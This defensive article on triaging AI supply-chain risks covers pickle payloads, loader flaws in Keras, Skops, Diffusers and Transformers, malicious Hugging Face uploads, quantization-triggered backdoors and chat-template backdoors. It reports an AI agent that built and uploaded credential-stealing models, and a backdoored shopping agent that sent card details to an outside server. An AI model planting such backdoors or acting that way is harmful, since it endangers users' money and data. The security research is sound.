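# Automated triage of vulnerabilities in AI supply chains: pretrained weights, datasets and plugins

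## The components of an AI supply chain and the task of triage

An AI supply chain consists of the trained models, training data, software that loads them and tools for AI agents that an AI system takes from outside the organisation that runs it. Triage means deciding which reported security problems in these components are real, how urgent each one is and what to do about it. Automated triage gives part of this work to software, such as a scanner that looks for malicious code in model files or a language model that reads the scanner's output.

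The main reason to automate triage is volume. Users mostly get open models and datasets from model hubs, which are public sites where anyone can publish and download them. The largest hub is Hugging Face, whose *Models* page listed 3,192,960 models on 28 October 2026. It also hosts over a million public datasets, according to its *Hub documentation*. Users created about two million repositories (each holding one model, dataset or hosted application) in the first ten months of 2026, according to IT之家's *Hugging Face 开源生态报告* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the company's autumn report. That is roughly 6,600 a day, far more than people could inspect by hand.

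### What one application takes from outside

The Coalition for Secure AI's industry paper *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) divides the supply chain into data, model, application and infrastructure. The cyber agencies of eight countries use similar headings in NCSC New Zealand's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* and add third-party services. Deciding about a particular file requires a more detailed list, which is easiest to get by following a single application.

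Suppose a shop wants an assistant that answers customers' questions about their orders. Its developers build it from several components, starting with the base weights of an open model, which are the numbers the model learned in training. They add an adapter, a small file of extra weights that shifts the model towards support work. The weights come with a configuration file, which describes the model's structure, and a chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model receives. The developers also fine-tune the model (train it further) on a public dataset of support conversations. Loader packages, the libraries that read these files and rebuild their contents in memory, come from a public package index. A tool server provides functions the assistant can call, such as looking up an order, usually over a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). An agent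 skill, a package of written instructions that often includes scripts, guides the assistant through a refund.

| Component | Who can change it | When the system reads it | With what privileges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base weights | The publisher, and anyone who steals the publisher's hub credentials | Before fine-tuning and whenever the serving program starts | The serving program's, if the file format can run code; otherwise only influence over output |
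| Adapter | Often a single hub user | At start-up, or when a request calls for it | Same as the weights |
| Configuration | Anyone who can write to the model's repository | Before the weights | Can point the loader to Python code in the repository, which runs if the user allows it |
| Chat template | Anyone who can write to the repository, or who repackages the model | At every request | Runs inside the serving program and shapes all the text the model sees |
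| Dataset | The publisher; for a list of web links, also the owners of the linked pages | During fine-tuning | The training job's; afterwards, influence through the weights |
| Loader packages | Their maintainers, and the maintainers of every package they depend on | At installation and at every start | Whatever the installing or serving account may do |
| Tool server | Its operator, at any moment if it runs remotely | Descriptions when a session opens, functions at each call | Its own process's, plus any credentials the shop gives it |
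| Agent skill | Its author in the skill registry | Description when the agent chooses, the rest when it acts | The agent's own: files, network, other tools |

More people can change a component than its download page suggests. Hub users publish merged models, format conversions and quantizations (copies that store the weights at lower precision, to fit cheaper machines). *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats every such transformation as a place where someone could substitute weights or add unsafe loading code. If the shop downloads a quantized copy of a well-known lab's model, it trusts whoever made the copy as well as the lab. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that different teams within an organisation usually handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that between stages the model sits in storage, where one wrong permission could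 let an insider alter it.

Timing limits which defences can work. Code in a package can run during installation, before anyone queries the model, so testing the model's answers comes too late. The operator of a remote tool server can change it after an organization has checked it, and there is no new download to scan. Skills spread the risk over several stages. In the scheme of *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), the language model receives a skill's description when it selects tools, and the skill gets its broadest authority only at execution. An attack at an early stage can carry over into later ones. The attacker in *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) can only submit a skill or edit their own, and tries to word the skill so that it ranks higher in search and the agent then chooses it.

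A component's privileges depend mostly on which program reads it. Weights in a format that stores only numbers can influence what the assistant writes and which tools it calls. A file in pickle, Python's general storage format for objects, can also call functions while it is being loaded, with all the rights of the serving program. For the shop, those rights probably include access to a database password. Configuration files and templates are tiny compared with the weights, but they can also be used in an attack. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attacker who changes only these files and not the weights. Some applications also use a gateway library, which passes requests on to several model providers. A compromised gateway puts hostile code in the path of every request, as *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) notes.

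### Vulnerable, malicious, poisoned, backdoored

Organisations that assign CVEs (public identifiers, each for one known vulnerability) follow the CVE Program's *CNA Operational Rules 4.2.0*. The rules define a vulnerability as an instance of a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The word usually also implies that the flaw was unintended, whereas a malicious component is one that somebody built or altered to do harm. The rules forbid assigners to treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability, though they may issue a CVE when someone has altered a legitimate product to make it malicious. A hijacked release of a popular package can therefore have a CVE, but a malicious model uploaded by a stranger normally won't, so a team that checks its components only against CVE lists will miss it.

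Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger is present, such as a phrase in the prompt. Poisoning can create a backdoor, but it may instead make the model perform worse without any trigger. An attacker with write access to stored weights can also plant a backdoor without altering any training data.

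These definitions are harder to apply when a loader with a bug reads a harmless model file. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) reports that developers discussed CVE-2024-34359, an injection flaw in outdated copies of the loader llama-cpp-python that let a chat template run commands on the machine that loaded the model. The vulnerability is in the loader, and an ordinary file does no damage when the loader reads it, so a scanner that flags the file has flagged the wrong component. The organisation still needs to fix the loader, because the next file from an unknown source may exploit the bug.

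Researchers sometimes upload model files that open a calculator or print a message when loaded, to show that an attack route works. Scanners should flag these files because they use the same mechanism as a real attack, and organizations should keep them out of production. But the files aren't meant to do harm, and the CVE rules bar identifiers for flaws that people plant for teaching or research. Whether the files are labeled malicious mostly affects statistics, because two evaluations that count them differently will report different error rates for the same scanner.

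Some models have a structure that the standard loader does not support, so the publisher ships Python code with the weights and the user enables an option that lets the loader run it. Under the CVE Program's rules, a well-documented non-default setting that an authorised user turns on should not count as a vulnerability. Needing custom code also does not make a model malicious. However, the user has agreed to run a stranger's code, so it is safer to read it first and pin the exact version, since the publisher could replace it later.

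Some publishers deliberately alter models so that they no longer refuse harmful requests, and usually label them "abliterated" or "uncensored". In October 2026, Hugging Face's list of trending models included several with these labels in their names, one of which had 1.73 million downloads. The change is neither a backdoor nor a vulnerability, because the publishers disclose it in the name and it doesn't depend on a hidden trigger. Such a model may well be wrong for a support desk, but that is a matter of the shop's policy. Publishing the same weights under the original model's name, without the label, would deceive the people who downloaded them and would probably count as malicious.

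The reason to insist on these categories is that they call for different remedies. A vulnerability is an accident in software that its maintainers want to keep working. They can publish a version without the flaw, and users who install it keep the function and lose the danger. In a malicious component the harm is the purpose. Its publisher has no reason to repair it, a newer version from the same account deserves no more trust, and by the time anyone notices, the component may already have copied passwords or installed something else. The shop has to remove it, replace every credential it could reach and perhaps rebuild the machine. (Signs that someone has already exploited a vulnerability call for the same work, since a patch does not expel an intruder.)

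The compromise of Ultralytics, a widely used computer-vision package, involved both a vulnerability and malicious code. Attackers exploited a template injection flaw to publish versions that installed cryptocurrency miners. Fixing the flaw and publishing a clean release protected people who had never installed the bad versions, but everyone else also had to clean their machines. Backdoored weights are harder to repair because there is no malicious line of code to find and delete. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research in which backdoors in pretrained models survived later adaptation, so an organization that had used a backdoored model would also have to trace every model it had derived from it.

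### Triage as five decisions

Suppose the shop runs one of those outdated copies of llama-cpp-python. Its security team has five decisions to make.

1. What do we have? The team records every component with its origin and exact version. NCSC New Zealand recommends an AI bill of materials, an inventory of models and data to go with the usual inventory of software. If the old loader is missing from the list, nobody will connect it with a later warning.
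2. What looks wrong? Scanners, CVE lists and people produce findings, each a report that one component may be dangerous. Here a comparison with the CVE lists turns up CVE-2024-34359.
3. Is it real? The team confirms that its copy is an affected version. Many findings end at this point. Nguyen and colleagues came across complaints about a scanner that had flagged benign model files. Reassuring evidence needs checking too, since a matching hash (a short fingerprint of a file) proves only that the shop received what the publisher uploaded.
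4. How urgent is it? Much depends on reachability, meaning whether the system ever executes or loads the dangerous part, and on what an attacker could gain; scoring systems turn such considerations into numbers. If the server only ever loads one model with a template the shop wrote itself, the upgrade can wait a few days. If staff try out strangers' models on a machine that can reach the customer database, it cannot.
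5. What do we do? The team can upgrade, remove, isolate or block the component, or knowingly accept the risk. For the loader an upgrade is enough. For a malicious adapter it would not be.

Three quantities describe how well software handles the second and third decisions. Precision is the share of flagged components that are bad. When it is low, analysts spend much of their time on false alarms and may start to ignore the tool. Recall is the share of bad components that the tool flags. Low recall is harder to notice, because a missed component produces no alert. The base rate is the share of all components that are bad. When it is very low, even a small rate of false alarms among harmless components produces more flags than there are bad components.

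Nguyen and colleagues trained a small language model to pick out security-related posts from about 2.2 million developer discussions. Of the hits they checked by hand, 116 (13.3%) were wrong, so precision was about 87%. In a random test sample of 100 posts, 18 were security-related. A flag therefore raised the odds that a post was security-related from 18:82 to about 6.5:1, roughly a thirtyfold increase.

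*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites a study of 98,380 public agent skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16%. Multiplying those odds by thirty gives about 1 to 21, so a detector whose flags were right 87% of the time on forum posts would be right less than 5% of the time on skills. This estimate is rough because 100 posts is a small sample and the skill study may have missed some malicious skills, but even a detector twice as discriminating would be wrong in about nine flags out of ten.

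### What developers report and what they can fix

The 2.2 million discussions came from Hugging Face and GitHub and belonged to projects behind models that had at least one download and one "like" in January 2025. A keyword search caught only about 1% of posts. Nguyen and colleagues used the classifier to identify 312,868 security discussions. They then read a sample of 753, which took about 304 working hours, and sorted them into 32 types of issue and 24 types of solution under four themes. One post could have several labels.

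| Theme | Issues | Solutions |
|---|---|---|
| System and software | 945 | 369 |
| External tools and ecosystem | 339 | 289 |
| Model | 164 | 33 |
| Data | 77 | 6 |

The researchers defined security broadly enough to include accidents, so the headline number covers more than attacks. The largest group of issues (325) consists of incompatibilities that crash or destabilise a system. Unsafe deserialization, in which turning a stored file back into live objects can run an attacker's code, appeared 85 times. Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions cited a CVE, about one in a thousand. Many of the others would never qualify for one, so the gap exaggerates what CVE lists miss, but it does suggest that a triage team should also read developers' complaints. The Ultralytics compromise came to light partly because users asked on GitHub why the published package differed from its source code. The collection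 predates most of the growth in agent skills and contains little about them.

For models and data, concrete solutions were often missing. The table somewhat understates what developers could do, because a fix can fall under a different theme from the problem. When users of the machine-learning library TensorFlow reported that specially scaled images could deceive a model, the proposed fix was ordinary input validation, which counts as software. But much of the advice on models was to reword prompts or filter outputs, which left the model unchanged. All six data solutions concern confidentiality. They either anonymise text before training or restrict what the model reveals afterwards. None would have helped the user of img2dataset, a tool for downloading image collections, who reported that a dataset contained links to malicious and phishing sites.

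## Model files that run code when loaded

Unsafe deserialization made up only a small share of the complaints that Nguyen and colleagues read, but it lets an attacker use a model file to run code on the machine that loads it. The attack is easier with some file formats than others, and easiest with pickle.

### How a pickle file calls a function

The Python documentation's *pickle* page warns readers never to unpickle data that could have come from an untrusted source. Unpickling is risky because a pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object. Python runs them on a simple machine that keeps its working values on a stack, a pile that each instruction can add to or take from. The machine runs the instructions once, in order, and has no loops, conditions or arithmetic of its own.

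Most instructions put a number or text on the stack, or gather several values into a list. Attacks depend mainly on two others, GLOBAL and REDUCE. GLOBAL looks up a function by module and name, importing the module if necessary, and puts the function on the stack. REDUCE takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back.

Here is a complete and harmless pickle, which makes Python count the letters in the word "weights":

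| Instruction | What Python does | Stack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| PROTO 2 | Notes which version of the format follows | (empty) |
| GLOBAL builtins len | Finds `len`, the built-in function that measures length | `len` |
| BINUNICODE "weights" | Adds a piece of text | `len`, "weights" |
| TUPLE1 | Wraps the text as a list of one argument | `len`, ("weights",) |
| REDUCE | Takes both off, calls `len("weights")`, adds the result | 7 |
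| STOP | Returns whatever is on top | (returns 7) |

With a different function name and a different piece of text, the same six instructions could run a shell command. The machine has no loops or conditions, but the function it calls can use both. As the Python documentation explains, pickle stores a function's name but not its code, so the attacker needs a function that already exists on the victim's computer. Python's own library has several that will execute any text passed to them.

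Removing REDUCE would break ordinary models. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building neural networks, uses REDUCE to call the function that rebuilds each tensor (a block of numbers, such as one layer's weights). A safe loader therefore has to distinguish harmless calls from harmful ones. In Python, a developer can do this by replacing `find_class`, the step that turns a name into a function, with a version that accepts only names on an approved list.

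An attacker can add a function call to an existing model file without breaking the model. Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli (2024), in *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks*, downloaded popular models from Hugging Face and modified their copies to put a payload before the original model. The payload, which only created a text file, ran in 8,190 of the 8,604 pickle-based files. Most failures came from missing libraries on the test machine. The paper's headline figure, 96% of 10,528 files, also includes 1,906 ONNX and TorchScript files in which the victim had to execute the added text by hand. The experiment shows that almost any pickle model could carry a payload, so a model's working normally is no evidence that its file is clean. It doesn't measure how many published models are dangerous.

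### What each format can execute

PyTorch normally saves a model as a ZIP archive with a pickle inside, next to the raw numbers. Its loader has a weights-only mode, which restricts the usual name lookup to tensors and simple types such as numbers and text. Other formats avoid pickle. TorchScript stores a PyTorch model as a program that can run without Python. TensorFlow's SavedModel and ONNX store a graph of mathematical operations. GGUF, the usual format for running quantized models on one's own computer, holds numbers, settings and a chat template. Safetensors, which Hugging Face developed to replace pickle, is simpler still. It holds the header's length, a JSON header (structured text) describing the tensors, and then the numbers.

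| Format | What can execute at load | What can execute at inference | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including joblib | Any function Python can import | Whatever the rebuilt object contains | A restricted name lookup, if the developer writes one |
| PyTorch archive, full loading | Same as pickle | Same as pickle | Weights-only mode, the default since version 2.6 |
| PyTorch archive, weights-only | A short list of tensor-building functions | The model code the user supplies | The list itself |
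| TorchScript | Normally nothing outside its own restricted language | The stored program | Isolation |
| Keras (`.keras` and older HDF5) | Python code inside Lambda layers; objects named in the configuration | The same layers | Safe mode, on by default |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | Graph operations that set the model up | Graph operations, some of which can reach files and the network | Isolation |
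| ONNX | Nothing by design | Predefined operators, plus any extension library the user adds | The limited set of operators |
| GGUF | Nothing by design | The chat template, at each request | A sandbox for templates |
| Safetensors | Nothing by design | The model code the user supplies | The format has no way to express a call |

The program that reads a file marked "Nothing by design" may still have bugs. But the top and bottom of the table differ greatly. A pickle attack uses the format as designed, while an attack through safetensors would need a bug in the parser or a second file.

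Safer formats can store less. Safetensors can't store a model's architecture or the state of an unfinished training run. ONNX can store an architecture, but only if it can be built from ONNX's operators, and converters don't support many of the models in scikit-learn, a popular library for traditional machine learning. When the file doesn't include the architecture, the loader has to get it from an installed library or, if no library has it, from the publisher's own Python code.

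### Are the "safe" modes safe?

Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025), in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, tried to bypass two loaders that are advertised as secure and can restore a complete model from one file. One was the safe mode of Keras, a library for building neural networks. The other was Skops, which saves scikit-learn models and requires the user to approve any unfamiliar type. Both use JSON to describe the model. By manually reviewing the source code, the researchers found six previously unknown vulnerabilities, three in each loader, all of which let a model file run arbitrary code.

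The three in Keras followed one another in an instructive order:

- The configuration inside a `.keras` file lists the model's layers by module and name. Keras hardly checked these names, so a file could pass off an ordinary Python function as a layer and have Keras call it (CVE-2025-1550). Version 3.9 limited imports to a list of trusted modules, mostly Keras's own.
- That list included the functions Keras uses internally. The researchers built a model that called one of them to switch safe mode off, and then another to load a second, unrestricted model (CVE-2025-9906; a related CVE, CVE-2025-8747, covers downloading files by the same method). The maintainers tightened the list again.
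- For files in the older HDF5 format, Keras accepted the safe-mode setting and ignored it, without a warning (CVE-2025-9905). An attacker needed no ingenuity at all, only the old format.

Google's security team at first declined to fix the third flaw and told the researchers that it no longer regarded safe mode as a security boundary. "Loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code", the team wrote. The Keras maintainers later fixed the flaw in version 3.11.3.

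Two of the three Skops flaws occurred because Skops checked one field and acted on another (CVE-2025-54412 and CVE-2025-54413). The user approved a harmless-looking type, such as Python's integer, and the loader then called something else. The third flaw was in the code that generates a model's documentation page. If the model file was not a ZIP archive, Skops loaded it without warning using joblib, which is based on pickle (CVE-2025-54886). The Skops maintainers fixed all three.

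JSON is text and can't execute, but Keras and Skops used it to decide which Python objects to create, and pickle has the same flaw. Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's expressiveness matters more than whether it stores code or data. Most of the patches removed some flexibility, which supports their conclusion.

The researchers chose loaders with ambitious safety claims, so six flaws in two libraries are weak evidence about narrower modes such as PyTorch's. But PyTorch's mode has also had a flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code even when the user had asked for weights only. It was disclosed in April 2025 and fixed in version 2.6. These modes are still worth using because they turn an attack that works every time into one that needs an unpatched flaw. A team can look up which release was running, and should do so before closing a finding because "safe mode was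 on".

Digregorio and colleagues showed short loading scripts to 53 people with experience of sharing or loading models. With Keras's safe mode off, the average comfort rating was 4.5 out of 10, and 44 people worried about code execution. With safe mode on, the rating was 7.8 and eight people worried. PyTorch's weights-only setting, which permits much less than Keras's safe mode, raised comfort from 5.9 to 7.0. The sample was small and the researchers recruited it partly through social media, but the results suggest that the word "safe" reassured people more than the restrictions behind it warranted.

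### Code that arrives beside the weights

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language and other models, has an option called `trust_remote_code` that lets the loader run a publisher's Python code. The `auto_map` field in `config.json` names the files that define the model's classes, and the library imports them only if the user sets the option to `True`. By default, it stops with an error message advising the user to read the code first. Once the user agrees, the files run before the loader opens any weights, and the library doesn't restrict what they do.

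Diffusers, the company's library for image, video and audio generators, has the same option. In 2026 three CVEs showed that repositories could get around it. In *FaceHugger*, Zaban and Shani (2026), who found two of the flaws, trace all three to how Diffusers split its work. The function that downloaded a repository also checked whether it contained custom code. A later step read the files from disk, worked out which code the model needed and imported it. That step didn't repeat the check, so an attacker only had to make it find code that the check had missed.

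CVE-2026-44827 arose from the way a file name was built. If the user didn't specify a custom pipeline (the code that joins a generator's parts), the variable for its name held Python's empty value, `None`. The loading step added ".py" to this and looked for a file called `None.py`, which the check didn't look for. A publisher could include a `None.py` that ran hostile code and then returned a normal, working pipeline, so the user would see nothing wrong.

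CVE-2026-45804 was a race condition in Diffusers, which fetched and checked a repository's configuration, then fetched the rest of the repository in a second request. Unless the user had asked for a particular version, each request got the newest one at that moment. A publisher who changed the configuration between the two requests could have harmless text checked and hostile code loaded. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, which is too short to target one chosen victim reliably but more practical against many users. If a repository gets 100,000 fresh downloads a day, evenly spread, an average of 0.35 are inside the gap at any moment, so the attacker catches about one victim for every three changes. At 1,000 downloads a day, catching one would take nearly 300 changes. Each attempt also risks discovery, because people who start a download just after the change get the hostile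 configuration in the first request, and the check rejects it.

CVE-2026-44513 covers three cases in which the check examined the wrong repository or never ran. If the user took a model from one repository and its pipeline from another, Diffusers checked the first repository but ran code from the second. If the model was already on disk, Diffusers skipped the check because it had nothing to download, whether the code came from the hub or from the local folder. The local cases are a problem for careful organisations, because some of them download models to an internal store so that production machines never contact the hub.

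Zaban and Shani classify the whole group as "time-of-check to time-of-use" flaws, but only CVE-2026-45804 requires the attacker to win a race. In the others, the check and the import examined different things, so the time between them made no difference. OSV's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes the problem more exactly as a check placed in the download function instead of at the point where Diffusers loads the code. Version 0.38.0 moved it there. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the maintainers advise users who can't upgrade to search local copies for unexpected Python files and to read any pipeline that comes from a second repository. Pinning the version prevents the race but doesn't block the other routes. As of 27 November 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) contained no evidence that anyone had exploited the race.

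Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes the Transformers flaw of the same year, CVE-2026-4372. Transformers copied every field of `config.json` onto its own configuration object, including fields meant for internal use. One of these, `_attn_implementation_internal`, appears to affect only performance. It selected the code for attention, the operation by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. If its value looked like the name of a hub repository, Transformers downloaded that repository and imported it as a "kernel", a piece of optimised code. Transformers did this without checking `trust_remote_code`, so the repository's code ran even if the user had not set that option.

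The fix blocked the internal fields and required `trust_remote_code` for kernels from outside Hugging Face's official collection. Pluto Security would have preferred a list of permitted fields, because a list of forbidden ones only protects against fields already known to be dangerous.

The number of exposed machines is harder to estimate. Pluto Security counts about 232 million downloads of affected versions over 27 weeks, but the attack works only where the optional `kernels` package is installed, and that package had about 1.7 million downloads in the same period. The smaller number is the better guide, although downloads are a poor proxy for machines because automated build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Pluto objects that `kernels` is concentrated on servers with graphics processors, which tend to hold the most valuable credentials. That is a good reason to fix those servers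 first, but not to treat every copy of Transformers as an emergency.

The sources also disagree about which versions are affected. Pluto Security gives 4.56.0 to 5.2.x, because the kernel mechanism in question first appeared in 4.56.0. OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* entry covers every version before 5.3.0. A tool that relies on the database will therefore raise alarms about old installations that don't contain the vulnerable path. (They may well need an upgrade for other reasons.)

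Both libraries released their fixes before the CVEs were published. Transformers 5.3.0 came out on 4 March 2026 and its CVE on 24 May, 81 days later. The release notes mentioned a security fix in one line among routine changes. Diffusers 0.38.0 came out on 30 April. Zaban and Shani date the CVE for the race to 20 May, while OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026) entry gives 15 July. A team that waited for the CVEs before upgrading its loaders would have upgraded three to twelve weeks after the fixes were released, and during that time anyone could read the repaired code and work out the attack.

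Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-45946 · Hugging Face · Huggingface/Transformers* (2026) describes a related flaw in the loader for LightGlue, an image-matching model. The loader took the value of `trust_remote_code` from the downloaded configuration and let it override the user's refusal (CVE-2026-5241). Zaban and Shani also found that Transformers could fetch a newer version of the custom code than the one current when loading began, print a warning and run it anyway. Someone who had read and approved one file might therefore execute a different one.

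### Malicious models on Hugging Face

In 2024 the software-security company JFrog reported roughly 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code when loaded. The same year, Casey and colleagues loaded 12,973 models in isolated containers and recorded what each one did. They confirmed 14 as malicious, or about 0.1%. Nine of these opened a connection that gave someone else a command line on the victim's machine. The other five opened a web browser, listed files or printed a message, and were probably made by people trying out the technique. The count drops to nine if demonstration files, discussed earlier, are excluded.

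A case from March 2026 shows how little effort a working attack takes. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository whose configuration identified it as Qwen2, a well-known family of open language models. The paper estimates that real weights of that shape would take up about 300 MB, but the file was 10.2 kB and contained only a pickle that opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's machine to the attacker's through which the attacker can type commands. The file stayed online for three days and was downloaded 108 times. None of Hugging Face's scanners had flagged it, apparently because it used an old PyTorch archive format that they did not parse.

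Those 108 downloads can't be counted as 108 victims, because some may have come from automated tools and the file does no harm until someone loads it. The advisory doesn't list which PyTorch versions would have run its code. Current versions should block it, because weights-only loading has been the default since version 2.6, so the danger was mostly to people who had older versions or had turned the restriction off. The size comparison would have caught this file on any version, without any analysis of pickle.

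ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises JFrog's investigation of a campaign run on 24 November 2026. JFrog concluded with high confidence that an AI agent called ARTEX, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, had built, uploaded and tested the malicious models. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent. The first model was disguised as a tuned version of Llama 3.2. It carried the same credential stealer in Python files named in `auto_map`, two pickle files, and a chat template that tried to break out of its sandbox. The stealer collected passwords and access keys from the machine's environment and uploaded them to the attacker's repository on Hugging Face, a site that many companies allow.

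Fourteen seconds after the upload, the payload ran on the agent's machine and published the agent's API key and database password. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, released a second model that had no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning because there was no pickle to examine. The company disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the payload had sent anything back from a real victim.

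The payload was ordinary and the agent was careless, but the agent moved from a model with pickle files to one without them in an afternoon. According to ThreatRoundup, PyTorch's default setting already blocked the two pickles, and the template trick failed against Transformers because it renders templates in a sandbox. The Python files would have worked against anyone who set `trust_remote_code=True`.

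### Would banning pickle be enough?

The case for banning pickle is strong for model weights. Pickle's weakness is part of its design, so no patch will remove it, and a language model's weights are just numbers, which safetensors can store. A ban would have stopped the fake Qwen2 model without any scanner having to analyze the file. Software can also enforce a ban reliably if it checks each file's contents. A rule based on file extensions would be easy to evade, since the joblib fallback in Skops opened pickle files regardless of their names.

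Casey and colleagues examined 22,834 model files in 4,023 popular repositories, and their data can be used to estimate how much a ban on pickle files would have blocked in 2024. They classed 59% of the files as unsafe, but that includes NumPy arrays and ONNX files, which don't run code in an ordinary load. Pickle-based files made up about 38%, and safetensors files 41%. The share of pickle has probably fallen since, at least among new language models. Many repositories also offer the same weights in both formats, and their users lose nothing by refusing the pickle version.

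In other cases, the drawbacks of giving up pickle are harder to avoid, and an organisation that bans it outright will have to grant some exceptions. Someone who wants to resume an interrupted training run needs the state that safetensors leaves out. Users of scikit-learn may have a model that ONNX can't express. XGBoost, another popular library for traditional machine learning, has a safe JSON format, but its documentation recommends pickle for distributed training because the JSON omits some settings. People also keep using old software for a long time. Digregorio and colleagues found that some Keras versions from 2023 still had more downloads than most of the newer releases containing the security fixes.

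The larger objection to banning pickle is that it closes only the easiest route, and many of the attacks in this section didn't need pickle. The attacks on Keras and two of the Skops flaws used JSON, those on Diffusers and Transformers used configuration and Python files, and the agent's second model had no weights. GGUF files don't contain pickle either, yet ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) reports five malicious ones that worked through their chat templates.

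A ban on pickled weights is therefore worth having, but code needs a rule of its own. The shop with the support assistant can easily follow the ban, because its base model and adapter almost certainly exist as safetensors. For code, it should leave `trust_remote_code` off unless someone has read the Python files, pin the version they read, and keep the loaders up to date even when no CVE requires it. If the shop needs an old checkpoint that exists only as a pickle, it can convert the file once. The machine that does the conversion has to load the pickle, so it is the one most likely to run a payload. It should have no passwords, no network connection and nothing else on it, and the shop should pass only the safetensors file to the server that can reach the customer database.

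## Harmful behaviour stored in weights and chat templates

Suppose the shop has banned pickle, switched off remote code and patched its loaders. Loading the model no longer runs untrusted code, but the shop still sends the model's answers to customers and lets it call functions, including one that issues refunds. If somebody has trained the model to approve any refund request that contains a certain odd phrase, the shop loses money. A scanner that searches the weights for code won't detect this, because the weights contain only numbers and the refund function works as designed. A coding model can do similar damage by writing a security flaw into a program that a developer then installs.

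### What counts as a backdoor

*You Are the Trigger* (2026) defines a backdoor by how the model behaves on clean and on triggered inputs. In symbols, let f be the model that the user expects, f′ the model they received, and T the set of situations that the attacker chose as triggers. Then f′ has a backdoor if

- for x outside T, f′(x) is practically the same as f(x);
- for x inside T, f′(x) is, with high probability, an output the attacker wants.

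Researchers measure the two conditions separately. One measure is the loss of quality on ordinary inputs, and the other is the attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output.

The x in this definition must include everything the model runs with, because a trigger need not be a word in the user's message. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a "sleeper agent" model that behaved normally when the context gave the year as 2023 and followed a hidden policy when it gave 2024. *You Are the Trigger* cites attacks triggered by a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model.

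An attacker can put the hidden rule in several places, and each one defeats a different check.

| Where the rule is | What the attacker changes | When it acts | A check that misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model's numbers, usually through poisoned training examples | When the trigger appears | Ordinary test questions |
| Computation graph | The model's structure, by adding a malicious module | When the trigger appears | Examining or replacing the weights |
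| Adapter | The adapter's own weights | When the trigger appears and the adapter is loaded | Testing the base model alone |
| Weights, hidden until quantization | The full-precision weights | Once somebody quantizes the model | Testing the full-precision version |
| Chat template | A few lines of script | When the trigger appears in the conversation | Comparing the weights with the original |

With safetensors, a malicious module would have to arrive in the publisher's Python code, while an ONNX file can carry one itself.

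### A backdoor that appears after quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a few permitted values. Suppose the nearest permitted values are 0.30 and 0.40. A weight of 0.37 becomes 0.40, and so would any other weight between 0.37 and 0.40. Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, used this slack to hide a backdoor:

1. They fine-tuned a model until it misbehaved.
2. They quantized it and recorded, for every weight, the interval between the original value and the rounded one.
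3. They trained the full-precision model to behave well again, but let each weight move only within its interval.

The published full-precision model then passes its tests. When someone quantizes it, rounding undoes most of the small corrections from the last step and brings the misbehaviour back.

The common GGUF methods, called k-quants, make this harder than in the example. They process weights in blocks of 256 and choose the scale of each part of a block to minimise the total rounding error. Moving one weight can therefore change how its neighbours round, so an attacker can't calculate exactly which moves are safe. Egashira and colleagues found that approximate intervals were good enough if they froze the weights that mattered most for the scales, which left roughly 75% to 82% free to move.

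The experiments covered three language models and nine k-quant types. The gap between the quantized and full-precision versions was 88.7 percentage points for writing insecure code, 85.0 for inserting content chosen by the attacker and 30.1 for refusing harmless requests. A single published model could carry the attack for all nine types at once.

In this attack, the person who makes the quantized copy can be honest, and is usually a volunteer with no reason to suspect the original. A record proving that the conversion was faithful would not help, because a faithful conversion activates the backdoor. The attacker must have trained and published the full-precision model, so an unknown account's fine-tune is riskier than an established lab's release. In either case, the shop should test the quantized file it will run.

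### Backdoors in chat templates

Changing a chat template takes much less effort. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines the attack in the same form as above. The altered template produces exactly the same text as the original unless the user's latest message contains the trigger phrase. If it does, the template puts the attacker's instructions at the start of the prompt, ahead of the operator's. The attack adds fewer than ten lines to the template, leaves the weights untouched and requires no training. A sandbox doesn't stop it, because the template only assembles text.

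To separate the effect of the template from that of the trigger phrase, the researchers ran 18 models with clean and altered templates, each with and without the trigger. In one experiment, the trigger was "please answer precisely" and the hidden instruction asked for plausible errors. When the trigger and the altered template were combined, accuracy on factual questions fell from about 90% to 15% on average. With only one of them, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. The wrong answers were fluent. For example, when asked what Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model replied that he wanted him to become a doctor, but the correct answer was a priest.

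A user might well type the phrase unprompted, so the attacker doesn't have to be present. In a test with a shopping agent, the behaviour was triggered when a card-number field and a security-code field appeared at checkout. In all four triggered trials, the agent sent the customer's name, address and card details to the researchers' server, then completed the purchase normally.

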